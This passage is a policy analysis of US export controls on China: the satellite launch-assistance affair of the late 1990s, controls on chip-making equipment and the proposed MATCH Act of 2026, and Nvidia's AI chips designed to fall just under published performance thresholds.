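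In *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, the House Select Committee relied partly on a 1998 interagency review. According to the committee, the reviewers were most concerned that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies diagnose faults, which could make all their rockets and missiles more reliable. China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. The timing fits the committee's account, but Chinese engineers were also making their own improvements after a series of embarrassing failures.

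Loral replied that its employees had acted in good faith and had not harmed national security, though it admitted that "mistakes were made". Independent critics questioned the military value of the help. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists argued that a satellite rocket is longer than a missile, has a bigger nose cone and suffers different stresses. His argument is a good answer to the charge about Hughes's nose cone advice but a weaker one for Loral's review, which dealt with a guidance system that the committee thought China could adapt for a new mobile missile.

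The Senate Intelligence Committee ran its own inquiry and found no evidence that China had built American technology into its deployed missiles. It thought help from other foreign sources had probably mattered more, but agreed that the American information could improve future missiles. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said any transfers had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally". The public evidence supports his judgement better than it supports the most alarming claims.

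The companies settled with the State Department, and the Justice Department dropped its criminal investigations. Lockheed Martin's case concerned its 1994 assessment of a Chinese rocket motor.

| Company | Settlement | Penalty | Spending on compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | June 2000 | $8 million | $5 million | $13 million |
| Loral | January 2002 | $14 million | $6 million | $20 million |
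| Hughes and Boeing, which had bought its satellite business | March 2003 | $20 million | $12 million | $32 million |

Loral admitted nothing. Hughes and Boeing, which faced 123 charges, acknowledged that the offences were serious and expressed regret for not obtaining licences. The sums were modest for companies that could earn $200 million from a single Chinese satellite, and the change in the law cost the industry more.

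### The 1998 law

At the July 1998 hearing, Steven Dorfman, the vice chairman of Hughes, proposed a narrower remedy. The State Department would take charge of launch-failure reviews, and Defense Department monitors would attend every Chinese launch at Hughes's expense. The Commerce Department would keep jurisdiction over the satellites.

Congress adopted stricter versions of both safeguards and took satellite licensing away from Commerce. The defence bill that Clinton signed in October 1998 returned all commercial communications satellites to the munitions list from 15 March 1999. It also required a licence for any failure investigation and a detailed justification for each new waiver. The House had voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China, but the final bill left out the ban.

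The case for returning satellite licensing to the State Department was mixed. Loral's review took place in spring 1996, months before the transfer to Commerce took effect, so the transfer could not have caused it. But Commerce had mishandled the Apstar-2 findings. GAO later examined the licences for 43 launch campaigns in China, Russia and Ukraine and found five safeguard conditions in 35 of them. Commerce had issued the other eight.

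The industry tried to soften the law before it took effect. The White House reportedly worked with satellite companies on an executive order that would have kept a role for Commerce, until the chairmen of six congressional committees warned Clinton against defying the legislation. In January 1999, Stone reported, satellite lobbyists were urging State not to impose lengthy procedures. State's plan let Commerce comment on applications but gave a veto only to Defense. According to Lamb, State then went beyond the law's immediate target by also treating satellite components as munitions and demanding new agreements from foreign operators whose American satellites had been in orbit for years.

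### How much business did the rule cost?

In February 1999 the administration refused Hughes an export licence for a satellite ordered by a Chinese-backed mobile telephone venture, because it feared that the Chinese military would use the satellite. The venture cancelled the $450 million order in April.

The Satellite Industry Association, the manufacturers' lobby, told members of Congress in 2001 that the American share of orders for large communications satellites had fallen from 76% in 1997 to 45% in 2000, with European firms taking the rest. Orders to American firms fell from 19 to 13, while orders to European firms rose from about 6 to 16. The association measured the decline from a peak year, and part of the decline may have come before March 1999.

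Dorfman had told the Senate that Hughes could lose orders because of uncertainty over licences. Foreign customers insisted on a full refund if Hughes failed to get a licence, so every sale carried a risk that European competitors did not face. But GAO found in 2001 that State and Commerce took about the same time to review licences, which undermines the complaint that State was slower.

Lamb, who thought the 1999 rules did more harm than good, also blamed unfavourable exchange rates, new foreign competitors and European governments' support for their own space industries. Others pointed to a slump in demand. Worldwide commercial launches fell from 40 in 1998 to 16 in 2001. The slump helps explain why American factories were short of work after 2000, but not why their share of orders had already fallen. The rules probably caused some of that fall in share, but the available figures don't show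 how much.

China lost business as well. Its rockets made four commercial launches in 1998 and none from 2000 to 2002, partly because new missile sanctions blocked satellite exports from September 2001. The American rules also covered components, so a European company that used a controlled American part needed Washington's permission to launch from China. The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, responded by marketing satellites as free of such parts. China launched one of them, Chinasat-6B, in 2007. The claim was not entirely accurate, because the American components maker Aeroflex had exported parts for these satellites without a license. In 2013 Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million settlement with the State Department over these and other unlicensed exports.

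### The partial reversal of 2013 and 2014

In April 2012 the Defense and State departments advised Congress that most communications satellites could return to Commerce's list without harming national security. The defence bill that President Obama signed in January 2013 let him move them, and most went back to Commerce in November 2014. State kept the satellites with the most sensitive military features, and it still controlled American help with launch-failure investigations.

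This was close to what Dorfman had proposed in 1998, except that Hughes had wanted to keep selling to China. The 2013 law barred exports of satellites and their parts to China, including for launch.

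## Chip-making equipment and the contest among American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers

The French satellite maker Alcatel responded to American export rules by advertising satellites without American parts. Makers of advanced chip-making equipment cannot easily do the same, because Dutch and Japanese machines contain American components and software. This gives Washington a way to control foreign machines, and it has given American manufacturers a reason to want such controls. They opposed limits that applied only to them, and when those limits came, they asked the government to restrict their foreign competitors too.

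### What the machines do

A chip starts as a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive layer on top, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. Inspection machines look for defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below. A factory repeats these steps dozens of times to make an advanced chip, and one bad layer can ruin it.

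The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which draw the finest patterns. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines shine light of a longer wavelength through a film of water. ASML also dominates that market, where its only competitor is Nikon of Japan. A chipmaker without EUV can still draw fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on a DUV machine, although this takes longer and spoils more chips. China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, works this way, using ASML's NXT:2000i class of DUV machines on its 7-nanometre production lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

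Three American companies lead in much of the remaining equipment: Applied Materials in deposition, Lam Research in etching and KLA in inspection. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with Applied Materials and Lam. A factory cannot skip a step, so a country that lacks one kind of machine cannot make advanced chips. China is weakest in lithography, where CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* estimates that domestic production meets only about 1% of its needs.

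### The EUV refusal and the American rules of October 2022

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. The Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale, and it let the licence expire in 2019. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Losing the sale cost the company little at first, because China accounted for only about 12% of its sales in 2019 and chipmakers elsewhere wanted the machines.

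The next restrictions, which BIS imposed in October 2022, fell mainly on American firms. They limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. An American supplier needed a licence to sell equipment to a Chinese plant making processors at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, or comparably advanced memory chips. US citizens and residents also needed permission to support such plants. Within days American toolmakers were withdrawing engineers from the Chinese memory maker YMTC, and ASML had told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

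Lam expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales in 2023, and Applied Materials expected to lose about $2.5 billion in sales in its next fiscal year. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, said it understood the security goal but asked the government to work with other countries to "level the playing field".

ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, thought the controls favored American suppliers. In December 2022 he told the Dutch newspaper NRC that ASML had already made its sacrifice by giving up EUV sales to China, and that American sellers of other equipment had benefited. He said they earned 25% to 30% of their revenue in China, against about 15% for ASML. His figures were right, and they also show why the American companies, which relied more on China, wanted their foreign competitors restricted too.

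### The Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023

The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. From 23 July Japan required export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment, and from 1 September the Netherlands required them for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer deep-ultraviolet immersion machines. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target.

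The allied rules restricted only listed machines, while the American rules also restricted sales according to which factory would use the machines. Tokyo Electron or ASML could therefore sell an unlisted machine to an advanced Chinese plant that Lam or Applied Materials could not supply at all. In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association complained to BIS that companies in the Netherlands, Japan and three other countries could still equip and support such plants.

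Washington had closed part of this gap in October 2023 by claiming authority over exports of two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, to advanced Chinese factories. It based this claim on any American content in the machines, however small. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models in September 2024, which restored its control over Dutch exports, but ASML was still not free to make the sales.

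Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive, warned in early 2023 that China would build its own machines if it could not buy them. His successor, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that the American campaign had become more "economically motivated". Both men had sales to protect, but Fouquet's suspicion was reasonable because American toolmakers were by then asking for restrictions on the Dutch government in the name of fair competition.

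### Record sales and stockpiling

Chinese orders rose sharply while governments were tightening the rules. The companies' own accounts show how much of their revenue came from China:

| Company | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 14% | 36% |
| Applied Materials | 28% | 37% |
| Lam Research | 31% | 42% |
| KLA | 29% | 43% |

China accounted for about 44% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2024. The American companies had expected large losses, yet Applied Materials' sales to China grew from about $7.3 billion to about $10.1 billion. Applied may have lost the advanced orders it feared losing, but Chinese demand for equipment it could legally sell more than made up for them.

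Some of this buying was stockpiling. The Dutch government announced its measure in March 2023, nearly six months before it took effect, and then let ASML ship under existing licences until the end of the year, so Chinese factories had good reason to buy early. ASML gave another explanation, saying it had been filling less than half of its Chinese orders and could deliver the rest when customers elsewhere postponed theirs. China was also expanding production of older chips, for which most of the equipment remained legal.

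The later figures are consistent with a wave of early buying. China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 27% in 2025, according to CSIS, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company expects about 20% for 2026. The AI boom was also increasing ASML's sales everywhere else, so the fall in China's share does not prove that Chinese buyers had stockpiled. The three American toolmakers had combined Chinese revenue of $19 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, although direct shipments from the United States to China had fallen by 34%. These companies also manufacture in Asia, so American trade statistics miss many of their sales.

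### Exemptions and the servicing gap

In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the foreign direct product rule to chip-making equipment. The rule applies American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The extension could have covered equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron, but BIS exempted equipment exported from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The exemption did not cover Malaysia or Singapore, where Lam and Applied Materials have large factories. It rewarded allies that had adopted their own controls and avoided a confrontation with them, but it did not address the American companies' main complaint.

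Chipmakers from allied countries got separate treatment for their factories in China. In 2022 the United States gave Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, which make a large share of their memory chips in China, temporary permission to import American equipment there, and in 2023 it made the permission open-ended. The Trump administration replaced the open-ended permission with annual approvals at the end of 2025.

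The largest remaining difference is over servicing machines that Chinese factories already own. American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Their engineers work at the plants full time, calibrating machines and replacing worn parts. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, estimated that Huawei's machines would last a few years.

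ChinaTalk is doubtful, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser light source, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company might supply a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell copied parts. The forecast of a shutdown within a year therefore assumes that Chinese factories would fail to solve these problems despite having strong reasons to do so. A gradual loss of output seems more likely, with lithography affected most.

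### Penalties for illegal sales

The most important enforcement case involved Applied Materials. After BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, Applied shipped ion implanters, which add electrically active atoms to silicon, from the United States to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to SMIC, without licences. In February 2026 Applied agreed to pay BIS about $252 million, twice the value of the shipments. BIS had imposed larger penalties, including $1 billion on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and $300 million on the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023 over sales to Huawei.

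The penalty was large relative to the shipments concerned but small compared with the company's legal trade, equaling about nine days of its Chinese sales in fiscal 2024. Commerce also fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 in November 2024 for sending $17.1 million of wafers to an affiliate of SMIC, a violation GlobalFoundries had reported itself. Manufacturing Dive cited fines against both companies in its coverage of the 2026 bill to tighten equipment controls, but most of the trade that worries the bill's sponsors is lawful.

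### The House committee's report of 2025

In *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025, the House committee on China found that the five big toolmakers had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of their combined sales. Some of the buyers reportedly had links to Huawei. The committee wanted the United States and its allies to restrict sales of more types of equipment to all of China, and to control exports of the components that Chinese toolmakers need to build their own machines.

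Mark Dougherty, who led Tokyo Electron's American business, replied that the industry's Chinese sales were already falling in 2025, partly because of new rules. Sales were indeed falling, at least for ASML, but from a record high. Dougherty also welcomed closer coordination between Washington and Tokyo, which could equally mean looser American rules or tighter Japanese ones.

The committee's total is good evidence that controls had not stopped China from buying equipment in bulk, but weaker evidence about advanced chips, because it includes machines for making the older chips used in cars and appliances, which the rules deliberately did not restrict. Supporters of tighter controls have also exaggerated the numbers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said China had exploited loopholes to buy "hundreds of billions of dollars worth of advanced tools". Even at the record rate of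 2024, the five companies would need more than five years to sell China $200 billion of equipment of all kinds.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The committee's recommendations helped lead to the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the first version in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. Under the bill, officials would list the critical equipment that China cannot make for itself and the factories that produce its advanced chips. They would then ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to ban sales of that equipment anywhere in China and to refuse the listed factories almost everything.

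If an ally did not comply by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself. It could claim authority over foreign machines with any American content, or with chips presumably designed or made using American technology, which would cover almost every advanced machine.

The terms for allies changed as the bill moved through Congress:

| Version | Time for allies to act | Servicing at listed factories |
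|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April | 150 days | Licence required, and officials would refuse it |
| House committee substitute, 22 April | 240 days | Licence required |
| Defence bill, as reported in December | 150 days | US permission required |

Extra time would help the allies change their laws, but it would also help Chinese buyers stock up. Under both House texts, officials could extend the deadline once, but only if they certified that doing so served national security despite the risk of stockpiling.

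The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) also explicitly addresses commercial competition. It would forbid any extension that would "harm the technology leadership of United States companies" relative to allied ones. Under another clause, nothing in the act directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice. American toolmakers had objected to such controls in 2022.

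Another change in April favoured Lam and Tokyo Electron, which dominate cryogenic etching, a way of cutting very deep holes in memory chips at low temperature. The original bill would have banned sales of cryogenic etching machines throughout China. A revised draft dropped that ban and kept only the countrywide ban on DUV immersion lithography machines, which are Dutch and Japanese products with no American competitor. Tom's Hardware reported that the etching ban had met significant opposition, but did not say from whom. Dropping it made less difference than it might have, because existing rules already keep cryogenic etchers out of advanced Chinese plants.

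Both House versions of the act would expire after five years, though ChinaTalk describes the act as close to permanent because a president could no longer loosen the rules alone.

### Who supports it

The bill has sponsors from both parties. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* counts 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors in the House. The Senate version came from Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim and Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Ricketts said weaker allied rules put "American companies last". The House Select Committee on China endorsed the bill again in a second report in April, according to its *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

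Micron, which makes chips rather than chip-making equipment, pushed hardest for the bill. Freifeld reported for Reuters in *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales* that the company, the only large American maker of memory chips, was a driving force behind it. Micron's representatives spoke to lawmakers throughout the drafting, and its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, met members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee in closed sessions. The company warned that China could come to dominate memory chips as it had solar panels.

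Two of Micron's fastest-growing competitors, YMTC and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), are among the bill's main targets. The bill would deny them equipment that Micron could still buy. Risch represents Idaho, where Micron has its headquarters, and Schumer represents New York, where Micron is building a very large factory. Ricketts, from Nebraska, has no such connection. Micron's interest in the bill doesn't make the security argument wrong, but the company's warning about solar panels concerns market share more than weapons, and Congress should weigh it as a competitor's argument.

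Freifeld's sources said that Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and Tokyo Electron were also lobbying on the bill, but did not say what each wanted. Binding Tokyo Electron to the same rules would help the American companies by removing its advantage in China, but wider bans would cost them some of their remaining $19 billion of sales there. They would presumably most like allies to accept the existing American limits and nobody to add new ones.

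### Who opposes it

The Dutch government has led the opposition. In June it lobbied against the bill, arguing that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress the same week, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, as Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported, citing Politico. People's Daily and Xinhua are Chinese state media and have their own reasons to publicise a quarrel among allies, but the European statements are on the record.

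The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls worked without leakage. He may be right about smuggling, but the bill's sponsors object mainly to what European law allows.

ASML has the most to lose. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, most of the company's business in China. JPMorgan estimated that the restrictions would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese news report. If China still provided a fifth of revenue by then, ASML would lose about half its Chinese business. German suppliers would suffer too. Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, said the measures would burden European companies disproportionately.

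CSIS raises three further objections. Cutting off CXMT and YMTC could worsen a memory shortage that had already raised prices by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Computer buyers would pay more, while Micron would gain. China could also retaliate against the allies, as it did after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. The disruption to Nexperia's supplies eventually stopped work at Honda plants in Mexico.

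The third objection, that Dutch and Japanese law does not let either government control goods outside the Wassenaar lists on its own, is overstated, because both governments did so in 2023. But each took months to act after reaching a political agreement, and a 150-day deadline would leave little time if they needed new legislation.

ChinaTalk argues that angering the allies is justified if one thinks the lead in chips is vital. It acknowledges that Reagan had to abandon his sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline after European governments told their companies to ignore them. But it notes that Washington has spent years negotiating over chip equipment, and that the allies have already accepted some American authority over it. It does not mention that European companies could build pipeline equipment under licences they already held, whereas ASML would need a continuing supply of American parts.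 That makes the American threat more credible than Reagan's was, but it also gives the Dutch a stronger reason to reduce their dependence on those parts.

### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to *MATCH Act* on wtfvote.us, an unofficial tracker. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that the White House and parts of the industry had already raised concerns about new limits on equipment. In July, lawmakers moved to attach the bill to the NDAA along with two bills on AI chips, a step that Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) described as a new escalation in the rivalry with China.

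The sponsors got the last consent they needed from a lawmaker on 3 December, from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. By then negotiators had agreed to require ASML and other foreign companies to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than ban such servicing outright. The effect would depend on how freely BIS granted that permission.

By 5 December Congress had not voted on the final defence bill. The White House had told European officials that the MATCH Act was Congress's own initiative, which left President Trump free to sign or veto it. If Trump signed the defence bill at the end of December with the 150-day deadline still in it, the Netherlands and Japan would have until about the end of May 2027 to match the American controls.

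## AI chips designed to fit the limits, 2022 to 2025

The American rules of October 2022 covered advanced AI chips as well as the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most AI chips, had more than 90% of the Chinese market, which the Cyprus Mail (2023) put at $7 billion. Until April 2025 it could keep selling there without changing the rules, because it designed chips for China that fell just below each new limit.

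A control threshold has to be a published number, because exporters must know which products need a licence. Chip designers can then use that number as a specification.

### The limits of October 2022

In late August 2022 Nvidia and its competitor AMD announced that the Commerce Department had restricted exports of their most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100. Nvidia said this put about $400 million of sales to China at risk in a single quarter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) released the general rule on 7 October and justified it by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and missiles, and watch its own citizens.

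Under the rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- Its processing performance was 4,800 or more. This figure is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each value a chip works with. Chips handle short values faster than long ones, and multiplying speed by bit length puts speeds at different lengths on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

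Nvidia's A100 datasheet (2021) gives 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992. The datasheet also gives a figure twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but that figure doesn't count under the rule. The chip's data link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Both limits fit the A100 so closely that officials probably set them with that chip in mind.

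The data link matters because developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. Slower links leave some chips waiting.

### The A800 and the H800

One month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed it was offering China a new chip, the A800. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, found its specifications on a Chinese distributor's website. The A800's link ran at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600 on the A100. Its processing speed was the same, so it still scored 4,992, but it did not need a licence because the requirement covered only chips that reached both limits.

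Nvidia said the A800 met "the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second point mattered because the rule also covered chips that a buyer could reprogram to reach 600. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department. It said production had begun in the third quarter, so it must have started work on the chip before the rule came out or within weeks of it.

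Wayne Lam, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, called the A800 a repackaged A100. He also thought its slower link was a clear downgrade for a data centre that used thousands of chips together.

Nvidia then made the H800 in the same way from its next chip, the H100. The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Because Nvidia cut only the bandwidth, it could lawfully sell China a chip with the same processing speed.

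### The limits of October 2023

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) concluded that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. Its new rule dropped the bandwidth condition, so a chip with high processing performance needed a licence whatever its bandwidth. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and covered the A800 and the H800.

BIS also gave processing performance a formal definition and a new name, total processing performance (TPP):

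TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the datasheet figure is usually 2 × MacTOPS, and the A100's score stays at 4,992.

Chipmakers could have avoided a limit on TPP alone by selling many small chips, each below the line, for buyers to combine. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. For chips meant for data centres, the two measures worked together:

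| Control on sales to China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, which officials would normally refuse | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence, which officials would normally refuse | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Advance notice to BIS | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Advance notice was a lighter control. The exporter notified BIS before its first shipment and could go ahead unless officials objected within 25 days. Sales to military users did not qualify.

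Industry helped write these measures. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation", and BIS worked out the new formula with its technical advisory committee on information systems. It also consulted its committees extensively about revising the limits. Exporters could now calculate a chip's status with more certainty, and designers could fit chips to the limits more precisely.

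### How the H20 fitted under the new limits

Nvidia responded with three more chips for China, the most powerful of which was the H20. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. This is 1.3% below the advance-notice threshold of 2,400, which equals 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second (Chiao, 2023, *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*).

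The H20 also had to stay below the density limits. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) describes it as a cut-down H100, and EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB* gives the area of chips in that family as about 814 square millimetres. At that size, the H20's TPP of 2,368 gives a density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have required notice at that TPP. A chip of the same size would reach 3.2 only at a TPP of about 2,600, so the 2,400 TPP limit was the tighter constraint on Nvidia.

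BIS had introduced the density measure to control small, efficient chips. The H20 met the density limit because it was a large chip and slow for its size. The H100, by comparison, has a density of about 19.4.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Chip-to-chip link (gigabytes per second) | Controlled under 2022 limits | Controlled under 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
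| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 990 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 990 | About 15,800 | Below 600 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Because BIS had dropped the bandwidth condition, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed, which is one and a half times the 2022 limit. Nvidia had slowed the A800 to stay under that limit.

### Why a slower chip was still valuable

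Like the MTOPS ratings of the 1990s, TPP ignores memory speed, which governs much of the work of running a trained model.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) from memory and performs about two operations with each one. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, so reading the whole model takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond. When the chip serves one user, it spends almost all its time reading from memory, so a faster processor would barely help.

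The H100 reads only 3.35 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia's datasheet, so it needs about 21 milliseconds for the same task. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that one of the new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running large language models. Memory speed alone accounts for a 19% difference.

The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many users at once. A chip can then read the parameters once and use them for every request, so each added request requires more arithmetic but no more reading of parameters. In the example above, the H100 would overtake the H20 at about 45 simultaneous requests. The real number would vary, partly because the chip must also read each user's conversation from memory. SemiAnalysis's figure therefore applies only to some ways of running a model.

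The H20 is much weaker at training, which depends more on processing speed. Matching the peak speed of one H100 would take almost seven H20s, which together would use nearly four times as much electricity. But the H20's fast links make it easier to combine in large numbers. Developers also increasingly train models by having them generate many answers and rewarding the best ones, and the H20 is useful for generating those answers because it runs models well.

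### What officials and Nvidia said in December 2023

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo addressed chip executives at a defence forum on 2 December 2023. *'We cannot let China get these chips'* (Martin, 2023) reports that she singled out Nvidia. If a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" in a way that let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

Nine days later Raimondo was friendlier. She told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China", because most of them would have commercial uses. She said the United States would withhold only the most powerful chips, which China could use to train its most advanced models. She quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as telling her, "Tell us the rules, we'll work with you." In Bloomberg Law's *US Looking Into Nvidia's AI Chips for China, Raimondo Says* (2023), she called Nvidia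 a good partner and said her department examined "every spec of every new chip".

The Commerce Department never moved as fast as Raimondo had threatened. The rule that stopped sales of the A800 came a year after Nvidia confirmed the chip. The H20 remained uncontrolled for the rest of the Biden administration, although its main specifications had been public since late 2023, and Nvidia later sold $4.6 billion of H20s in less than one quarter. Raimondo had complained at the forum that BIS had a budget of only $200 million.

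### The licence requirement of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a "combination thereof". Officials said they were concerned that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that AMD's MI308 also needed a licence.

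The new test covered the two kinds of bandwidth that TPP leaves out, and it was harder to design around. Nvidia could have built a chip with slightly less of each, but officials had set no numerical limit for the "combination", so the company could not be sure that such a chip would pass.

Nvidia first expected to write off $5.5 billion, but in its results for the quarter that ended on 27 April, it reported a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and for supplies it had agreed to buy (Nvidia, 2025). It also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. The charge and the lost sales overlap, because some of the chips it wrote off would have supplied those sales. The company could afford the loss, since its revenue for the quarter was $44.1 billion, 69% more than a year earlier, and its net income was $18.8 billion.

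In July the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all (Fortune, 2025). In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

### Compliance or evasion

Nvidia's defenders say it was reasonable to design chips that fell just within the published limits. The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging* argued that a threshold implies that anything below it is acceptable, and that Nvidia had designed the H20 "in good faith". It said that if officials restricted chips for being too close to the threshold, companies would waste design work and be unable to plan. The article blamed the Commerce Department for not setting the threshold where the department wanted it.

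This is a strong legal argument. Toshiba Machine had lied to its government about its exports, whereas officials knew what Nvidia's chips could do. BIS also acknowledged in 2023, in reply to a comment on its rules, that company compliance programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written".

The case against Nvidia is strongest for the A800 and H800, which complied with the 2022 rule but largely defeated its purpose. BIS wanted to keep China from training advanced models with military uses. It later found that chips outside the rule's limits offered nearly the same training ability, and it described its new density measure as a way to prevent "technical workarounds".

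The H20 is harder to judge because officials gave different purposes for the limits. If the aim was to slow the training of frontier models, as Raimondo said in December 2023, the limits did much to achieve it, since the H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing speed. But in the 2023 rule, BIS also expressed concern about China's deployment of AI models, and many of the military uses it had listed, such as planning and surveillance, depend on running models after training. For those uses, the H20 that Nvidia was selling to China could sometimes outperform the H100.

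Nvidia chose to design chips as close to the export limits as it could, and it profited every month that the limits stayed the same. Officials were responsible for leaving them unchanged. Chiao had pointed out in 2023 that the new limits still allowed chips with low processing speed and fast data transfer, and named the H20 as an example.

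## Nvidia's campaign to sell to China, 2025 to 2026

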